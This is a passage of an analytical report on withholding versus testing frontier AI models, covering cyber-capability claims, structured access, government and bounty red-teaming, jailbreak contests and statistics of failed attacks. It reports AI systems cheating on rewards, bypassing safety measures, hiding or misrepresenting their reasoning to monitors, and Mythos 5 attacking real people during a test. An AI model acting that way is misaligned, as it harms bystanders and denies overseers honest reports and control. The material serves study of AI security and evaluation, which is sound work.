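Most people could not check Anthropic's claims for themselves. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) complained that the company had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without disclosing how often the unfiltered model reported flaws that did not exist. Researchers had found that similar models could detect nearly every real flaw but could also invent plausible ones in correct code. Experts still have to sort through the output of such a model, which makes it less useful to an unskilled attacker.

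They also thought that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. The model was probably weakest on unusual software, such as the code in medical devices or industrial controls, but an attacker who knew one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness. They objected to one private company deciding whose systems got protection first. They credited Anthropic with acting responsibly, and they wanted independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers, but did not ask it to release the model to everyone.

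Some outsiders had tested the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated attacks with many steps. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, assembles the public evidence, including results from people with access to the model. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. On this index Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had considered its equal, was about three months ahead. Part of the confusion arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

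Epoch AI could not establish that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also received a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI did think the model probably produced fewer false alarms overall and judged severity better, which saves human effort.

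Anthropic later published data that answer part of Schneier's question about false alarms. By late May, reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated as serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He doubted Anthropic's figure for real flaws, by then 91.4%, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison mainly shows how few flaws anyone had fixed. The 245 withdrawn findings were about 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, which fits Anthropic's figure, although maintainers may reject more as they review the rest.

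Garrity's other points are harder to dismiss. Among findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard also showed 421 fixes, but its ledger showed 202.

Outsiders could therefore check the claim about exploits fairly well without a general release, but the claim about finding flaws much less well. Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. That is also hard to establish without the data he complained was missing. None of these tests could measure how much damage a general release would have done, though Epoch AI expected that software makers would have had to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

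### Publicity, money and computing power

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. In 2019, critics suspected OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 for this reason, and Lowe (2019) discussed the accusation in *OpenAI's GPT-2* within weeks of the announcement. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, applauded OpenAI's gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, so he was objecting to the publicity rather than the caution.

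Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who wondered whether Anthropic was using vague language to attract investment without scrutiny. The company did have something to gain, since it later sold shares to the public. It had also arranged to charge partners for the model once their free credits ran out, so it could restrict access and still earn some revenue. Withholding the model could therefore be profitable, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic withheld it for that reason, and nobody has produced an internal document or a witness to show that it did.

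Another theory is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists this as one of several explanations in circulation and mentions that the company made large computing deals before its next release. The timing is suggestive, but the theory's supporters have not supplied the figures for Anthropic's capacity in April that they would need to support it.

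On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have strong enough safeguards to release a model of this class, and that as far as it knew, no other company did either. Only a week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why it would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic may have finished its safeguards that week, or it may have lowered its standard under commercial pressure. Either way, its motives have little bearing on whether the model could build exploits, and some of the evidence that it could comes from outside the company.

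### Doubts inside the companies

Mills reported that by November 2026 many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

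These employees were afraid of what the models themselves might do, whereas OpenAI in 2019 was worried about people misusing them. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, which can include bypassing safety measures. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One said that models smarter than their makers would be able to trick them.

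This evidence is weaker than the evidence about Mythos Preview's exploits, because the sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results that an outsider could examine. It is also unclear how many employees share the view. But the evidence doesn't look much like advertising, because several sources criticised their own executives as out of touch with the risks, and some feared the executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, had also written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

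An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson committed their company to withholding any particular model.

Some people favor keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving customers only scientific or business products built with them. That would make misuse by outsiders harder, but it would do much less to prevent harm from a model that its developer cannot control, since employees would still run it. The incidents that Mills attributes to unreleased models include the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

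## The middle position: testing by selected outsiders

A developer can let selected outsiders attack a model without letting everybody use it. Most arrangements of this kind are based on structured access, an idea that Toby Shevlane developed in *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane pointed out that an AI system is a tool as well as information, so people can use it without holding a copy. Earlier debate had mostly treated AI systems as information that a developer either shares or keeps.

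The developer then has to restrict what people can do with the system, and stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering the system or working out its design. Both are easier when the system runs on the developer's own servers than when it runs on a user's machine. Shevlane was mainly interested in ordinary users, who could keep the safe uses of a model without getting the dangerous ones. But a developer can use the same controls to give a tester much more access than customers get, such as a version without safeguards, and withdraw it when the test ends. The bookshop could show one trusted attacker its classifier's scores and a list of past leaks, while customers saw only the usual chat window.

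Outside testing needs attackers who are capable, independent and free to report what they find, and selected outsiders can largely meet that need. Whether they do in a given arrangement depends on who gets access, what they can see and what they may publish.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had unusually deep access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both bodies several early versions of its constitutional classifiers, which guard some of its models. It also supplied models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. The testers received documents on the safeguards'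 design, known weaknesses and the detailed rules on what to block. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close.

With this access, the testers found a range of flaws, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but restructured the safeguards after one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that would have let through a whole class of attacks. The testers also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. It thinks long collaborations find more complex flaws than single evaluations do.

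OpenAI made similar arrangements. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models that monitor for misuse. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and found two new flaws. Its testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining these flaws with another kind of attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

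Governments can bring knowledge of weapons and intelligence work that few private testers have. A body that tests many models can also measure progress, which is hard to do from a single contest. For certain kinds of harmful request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so safeguards that take much more effort to break can still be broken.

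The US government has sought access to more companies' models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order the following month provided for a 30-day government review before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A further programme of government access and reporting followed the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

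### Contractors, bounties and public contests

A developer can also hire outside experts to attack its model. Contracted red teams suit subjects that need rare expertise, because under a contract the developer can share confidential material and give a few specialists a version of the model that would be dangerous in other hands. SecureBio's contracted tests of GPT-6.2 Astra could assess the model's biological knowledge separately from how well its safeguards hid it. But a small team is limited by what its members know, and it may hope for more work from the company it is judging.

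In a bounty programme, the developer pays for each valid flaw that outsiders report. Software companies have used bounties for years, usually along with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder may publish once the company has had time to fix the flaw. Bounties attract people the developer would never have thought to hire. Anthropic finds that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

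AI bounties often leave out the publication step. In its *Agent bio bug bounty call* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten of its biology questions, but required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Companies have good reason to do this, because jailbreaks are hard to patch completely and a published one may also work on a competitor's model. But the public then has to rely on the company to report what participants found.

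Public contests are open to nearly everyone and limit the danger by controlling the target. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The figures match a 2025 contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the institute's support. They imply that about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, yet every model failed at some point. Because the models were anonymous, a customer could not use the results to choose between them.

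### Anthropic's challenge of February 2025

Anthropic tested its constitutional classifiers with a private bounty and then a public challenge. In the bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. It used this version to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model it already sold, and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025.

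Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons that the system was supposed to refuse to answer. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. The system held for about five days. By the end, four participants or teams had passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was close to universal, and the other two combined several narrower ones. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

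That is about $15 for each hour of attack, which is cheap for skilled work. The rate was this low because nearly everyone else worked for nothing. The 339 participants spent about 11 hours each on average, or about 3,700 hours in total. A criminal group could pay for that many hours if the prize were valuable enough, but it would probably not get 339 people with different ideas.

The public challenge found a universal jailbreak and the private bounty did not, but this doesn't prove that the larger crowd was better, because Anthropic had made the version used in the public challenge less strict. The challenge carried little risk, because winners got answers from a model that was already on the market and that Anthropic did not consider capable of giving serious help with such weapons.

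In May 2025 Anthropic opened another bounty on the classifiers, worth up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and then deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4. The government testing described above covered that model and its successor, Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that 1,700 hours of red teaming on a newer design had found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. How reassuring this result is depends on who the attackers were and how hard they tried.

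### Researchers whom nobody invited

All these arrangements depend on an invitation or a set of contest rules. Many useful discoveries come from people working without either, who may be breaking a company's terms of service when they test its model. A rule against bypassing safeguards is reasonable when applied to criminals, but it also covers academics who want to know whether the safeguards work.

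*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to such researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them for good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts for that research. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help if they lose access halfway through a study.

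Researchers are hard to tell from criminals, since both may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers beforehand, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Either would give the developer less control over who gets access. They thought companies' own access programmes were no substitute, because a company can favour researchers it expects to be friendly.

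Vetting makes the proposal safer but leaves fewer people protected, and a company's promise does not bind a public prosecutor. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) noted in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that AI researchers were still at risk because policies were unclear and differed between companies. A safe harbour is most useful once a model is available, since it does not give anyone access to a model that its developer keeps internal.

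### Chosen testers, partial access, old versions

Critics of selected testing object first that the developer has too much control. The developer chooses the testers, decides how long they have and often approves what they publish. The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had been getting just days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would have missed them, and the resulting report might have been reassuring.

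Government testers reduce this problem because the developer does not pay them. They also publish findings that companies may dislike. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But a company that objects to such reports can stop supplying models, and a tester that knows this may soften its next report. A contractual right to publish, agreed before the work starts, would protect testers better than good relations with the company.

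Casper and colleagues also object that even skilled testers will miss flaws if they see only a model's outputs. Anyone with the parameters can search for jailbreaks far more efficiently than by trial and error. Testers with this access can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it has harmful knowledge that it was trained not to show, and they can examine its internal workings for signs of a problem that no test prompt has triggered.

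Even in the government tests of 2025, testers had classifier scores and unguarded models, which is much less than the full use of the parameters that Casper and colleagues want. More access also brings more risk. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. An outside laboratory that receives a model like this needs containment as good as the developer's. The institute published an account of its security changes in October.

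Testers may also examine a different model from the one customers get. The Financial Times reported that companies often ran safety tests on earlier versions, called checkpoints. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched. That may be true of a model's general abilities, but safeguards can change a lot between versions, as they did while SecureBio was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The best remedy is to test again after release, as the two governments did with Anthropic's classifiers, and to state which version each result covers.

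### The dispute over the UK institute

Leading AI companies voluntarily gave the UK institute early access to their models, but the arrangement nearly failed in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

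On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

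A senior US official explained the policy to Politico by saying, "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This resembles the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave some defenders a head start. It is a weaker reason for excluding the UK institute, which wanted to examine the models for dangers that would also affect Americans.

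The White House changed its mind within about three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute models before release. Reuters' account of that story, which the Straits Times ran as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment. The reported change allows the companies to share their models but does not require them to.

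On 1 December the AI Security Institute published another study of OpenAI's models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested them with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot switch these off, so OpenAI must have cooperated. But a study published after a model's release does not show that the testers had access to the model beforehand, when their findings could still have delayed the launch.

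The institute lost access at another government's request, although it still had its expertise and neither company had publicly complained about its work. A company may therefore be unable to keep a promise of early testing even if it wants to.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

Six American companies have since promised to hire a different kind of outsider, auditors or evaluators who assess whether a developer's internal controls work. They did so on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The accord also calls on developers to monitor risks and set up the internal controls.

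In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates for the safety commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

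None of these commitments requires anyone to attack the safeguards. An auditor could decide that the only way to learn whether a control works is to try to defeat it, or could just check that the company has written procedures and follows them. That check is useful because a safeguard that exists on paper may not be running, but it would not reveal a jailbreak. A company could also meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

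Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might even review controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and state what they did not examine. Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does have these gaps.

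Some auditors already combine the two kinds of work. Desai cites a joint service from the AICPA, an accountants' body, and AIUC, a certification company. The service pairs a conventional review of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. The testers repeat these tests every quarter, so the results have less time to go out of date. The accord's signatories could ask their auditors for a similar service, under a contract that includes adaptive attacks on the safeguards.

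## What a failed attack shows about a system's security

Government institutes, hired teams and members of the public can all attack a model and fail to break it. People who would release models and people who would withhold them disagree first about how much confidence to place in a model that has withstood such attacks.

Failed attacks cannot prove that a system is robust, no matter how many there are, but one successful attack proves that it is not. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that calling a system secure is partly a claim that certain things will not happen, which nobody can observe today. According to Nasr and colleagues, a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

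A failed attack is evidence that a system is secure, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the system had a flaw. Similarly, a silent smoke alarm is evidence that there is no fire only if the alarm works.

### Weak tests and strong tests

Suppose the bookshop's managers think there is a 90% chance that their chatbot has a serious flaw, one that would allow a universal jailbreak. That is a reasonable starting estimate, since AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The managers order a test, and the testers find nothing.

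If 900 of 1,000 chatbots like this one had a serious flaw, a weak test that finds such a flaw 20% of the time would catch 180 of them. The other 720 would pass along with the 100 sound ones, so a chatbot that passed would still have an 88% chance of being flawed. A strong test that finds the flaw 90% of the time would catch 810, leaving 90 flawed chatbots and 100 sound ones to pass. A chatbot that passed this test would have a 47% chance of being flawed.

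If *f* is the chance of a flaw before the test and *d* is the chance that the test would detect a flaw if there is one, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is *f*(1 − *d*) / (*f*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *f*). With no test, *d* is zero and the chance stays at *f*. So if a developer withholds a model and nobody attacks it, the absence of known breaks is no reason to trust its safeguards.

A more optimistic manager might start at 50%. The weak test would lower that to 44%, and the strong one to 9%. The two managers disagree about chatbots, but the weak test gives neither much reason to change their mind.

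Ten weak tests can add up to a strong one, but only if they use different attacks. If a system has a 90% chance of containing a flaw, and each test has an independent 20% chance of finding it, ten clean results would reduce the chance of a flaw to 49%. If all ten tests used the same attacks, the last nine would add almost no evidence. Carlini and colleagues warn researchers about this because some well-known attacks on image classifiers are nearly identical despite their different names.

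Testers seldom report how likely they were to find a flaw. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack works at all by trying it on defences that others have broken and on models that the testers have broken on purpose. The bookshop's staff could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the chatbot and count how many the testers find. Finding nine would suggest that the test is strong, although staff can plant only the weaknesses they can think of.

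Testing several models with the same attacks provides a similar check. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried 1,500 attacks on the flagship models of four companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shows that the attacks could work, but they may have been too simple to find any remaining flaws in the two better-defended models.

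### What a thousand failures leave open

Testers can also use the number of failed attempts to set an upper limit on an attack's success rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* failures we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects.

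After 1,000 failed attempts, the highest success rate that reasonably fits the results is 0.3%, although lower rates fit better. At 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If every success rate had seemed equally likely before the test, that chance would be about 50%, which is still high for a service that anyone can use. To bring the upper limit down to 0.003%, testers would need 100,000 failures in a row.

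FAR.AI's testers drew 1,000 of their attacks more or less at random from over 100 million possible combinations of known techniques. None was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the combinations, or about 300,000, might still be universal jailbreaks.

Even this limit is too optimistic, because the rule assumes that future attempts will resemble those in the test. Attackers learn from each refusal and from one another, so the assumption fits them less well than it fits patients taking a drug. FAR.AI also had an experienced red-teamer choose 500 combinations of the same techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of these were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An estimate of the red-teamer's success rate based on the random combinations would have been too low by a factor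 of 12 for Grok 4.5 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it and succeed nearly every time until the developer fixes the model. So even if a typical attacker rarely succeeds, the developer has to worry about the first success anywhere.

The calculation leaves out that a developer hosting its own model can suspend an account after a few suspicious requests. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts may never make them all. Suspending accounts helps less if the attacker can practise on a similar model elsewhere.

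### How false security arises

False security has several common sources, and people often recognise them only after someone has broken the system.

| Source | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Static tests | Known attacks almost never work, but new ones soon do |
| Small budgets | The success rate is still rising when the testers stop |
| A threat model that is too narrow | The break involves a subject, language or kind of access that the test left out |
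| Unpublished failures | A clean report appears, with no count of the tests that found flaws |
| Changes after testing | The report covers an older version, or does not name one |
| Stronger attackers later | A system that held for months fails quickly against a new method |

Static tests mislead partly because developers often train a defence on the same kinds of attack that testers later use against it. Nasr and colleagues point out that in most machine learning, a system that has learned only the familiar cases is still somewhat useful, but in security the attacker can choose an unfamiliar case. They observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public lists are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. FAR.AI's test was largely static, since it left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its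 clean results as "not a certificate of safety".

Carlini and colleagues suggest two simple checks for whether an attack failed because it ended too soon or never worked. Testers can double the number of steps in an automated attack and see whether it succeeds more often. They can also let the attacker alter the input more and more, until the attack should always work. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. Small computing budgets also make capability tests understate what AI agents can do. AISI found in 2026 that agents could solve harder tasks when testers raised the limit on computing power.

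A threat model can be too narrow even when the testing within it is excellent. Companies have put most effort into preventing biological misuse, and AISI often found the same model much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, published by FAR.AI, describes how a model can look robust in its developer's safety documentation before people quickly post its toxic answers online. Both results can be accurate because they concern different requests.

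A clean test result can be worthless to outsiders if the company hides the bad ones. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of having a flaw, and a company hires five independent teams that would each have a 50% chance of finding it. If all five find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 22%. But suppose the company publishes only one clean report and would have withheld any that found a flaw. If the system were flawed, at least one team would miss the flaw 97% of the time, so the published report leaves the chance of a flaw just under 90%.

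Outsiders' findings can also go unreported, since researchers who test a model uninvited may be afraid to report a jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and adds in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that even FAR.AI gets no guarantee that a company will act on its findings.

Companies also change models after testing. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain that developers often update closed models without announcing it, so researchers cannot tell which version a result covers. A newer version is not always safer. FAR.AI's red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in each of the other four fields.

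Finally, a failed attack becomes weaker evidence of security as attackers improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a 2025 test that found no jailbreaks is a poor guide to whether a model would withstand it. Attackers will also have better AI models to help them. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. Breaking into a network and jailbreaking a model take different skills, but a model that can do original security research may well be useful for both.

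### Breaks that matter less than they seem

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a trivial break as serious. A customer might post a screenshot of the bookshop's chatbot revealing that a romance ends with a wedding, even though the back cover already says so.

Researchers make this mistake partly because of how they score attacks. Many use another language model as a judge, and Rando and colleagues found that these judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attacker can also ask a model to repeat a harmful passage they have just typed in. The output looks bad, but the attacker learns nothing from it. Human judges have trouble too, because someone without expert knowledge cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

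Judges can also miss real breaks. Timm and colleagues compared their automated scoring with human labels on 600 answers. The scoring wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes, including 33% of those in biology. Misses at that rate could hide a universal jailbreak. If they were spread evenly, a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The actual misses can't have been spread evenly, since the scoring did record the ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, a result showing no jailbreaks in biology deserves somewhat less trust than one in hacking, where the scoring missed 11.4% of real successes. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case where a developer uses the judge as a filter. The system would then get a perfect score even if harmful answers got past the filter.

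A jailbreak may also matter less if it makes the model's answers worse, an effect researchers call the "jailbreak tax". Developers should not rely on this effect, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable, and AISI's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

A company that tightens its filters after every small break, such as an embarrassing screenshot, may never learn which restrictions it could have dropped. Herley points out that a new attack can always justify another safeguard, but no observation can prove that an existing one is unnecessary. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this did not refute the claim that such a password is insecure. The claim that a model is too dangerous to release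 is just as hard to refute while the developer withholds it.

### The cost and breadth of a break

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much effort each success took. Computer scientists were looking for a way to measure that effort long before chatbots. A *Conference Report* from 1996 describes an experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden asked students to break into a computer system. The times to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same no matter how long the system has already held.

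If attackers found jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the rule of three would work for hours as well as attempts. Red teamers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newer classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which would be consistent with a true average as low as about 570 hours per universal jailbreak, or 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. Real attackers do not succeed at a constant rate, so this is only a rough guide.

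The hours an expert needs to break a model's safeguards are easy to understand and reveal differences that success rates can hide. AISI found, for instance, that one model took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known jailbreak and another took more than seven hours with a new one, a 40-fold difference. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's team later took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. But the time needed also depends on the expert, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

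In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models where it found none, FAR.AI estimated a minimum cost of more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists at all. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which would cost extra to build, but a skilled attacker would need fewer attempts. Whether $14,000 is enough depends on the threat model, since it would discourage a bored teenager but probably not a group planning a mass killing.

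*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting the computing operations an attack uses, so that researchers can compare different methods on one scale. The computation needed to break a model varied up to about fivefold with the kind of harm. The paper also found that attackers could develop some attacks on a substitute model and then use them on the real target with a fraction of the computation a direct attack would need. A developer that measures only direct attacks on its own model may therefore overestimate its security.

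The effort needed to find a jailbreak should be considered alongside its breadth, because a narrow jailbreak that is easy to find may matter less than a universal one that is hard to find. Universal jailbreaks also vary in breadth. In FAR.AI's test, most universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one of the five fields, while the red-teamer found many more that worked in at least three.

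### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried. For an image classifier, researchers can calculate limits on its output that hold for every permitted alteration of a picture. If the label stays the same within those limits, they have certified the classifier's robustness for that picture.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness where they are available, but they noted in 2019 that these proofs cover only small alterations to the particular pictures researchers have checked, not new pictures from users. The best defences without proofs seemed to withstand far larger alterations, but the only evidence for this was that attacks on them had failed.

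Language models are harder still, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for them, because researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer and no limit on what an attacker may type. The bookshop could prove that its chatbot never prints the exact last sentence of a novel by checking every answer against a list, but there are countless ways to describe an ending, so it could not prove that the chatbot never gives one away.

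Proofs also depend on their assumptions. DFC, a candidate for the Advanced Encryption Standard, came with a proof that it resisted certain attacks. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* describes how researchers then attacked weakened versions with methods the proof did not cover. The designers accepted that such a cipher must be secure even without the part the proof was about, though they still thought the proof had some value.

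A more encouraging example is CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns programmers' code into instructions for a machine) whose developers proved that much of it works correctly. *The HACMS program*, an account of a project to build software without exploitable bugs, describes how John Regehr tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs. The bugs he found in CompCert were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the proof's assumptions about the hardware. Six years of processor time revealed none of the middle-stage errors that he found in every other compiler. AI developers could use similar proofs for the ordinary software around a model, such as the programs that control access to its weights, even if they can't yet use them for the model's answers.

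### A test that would justify confidence

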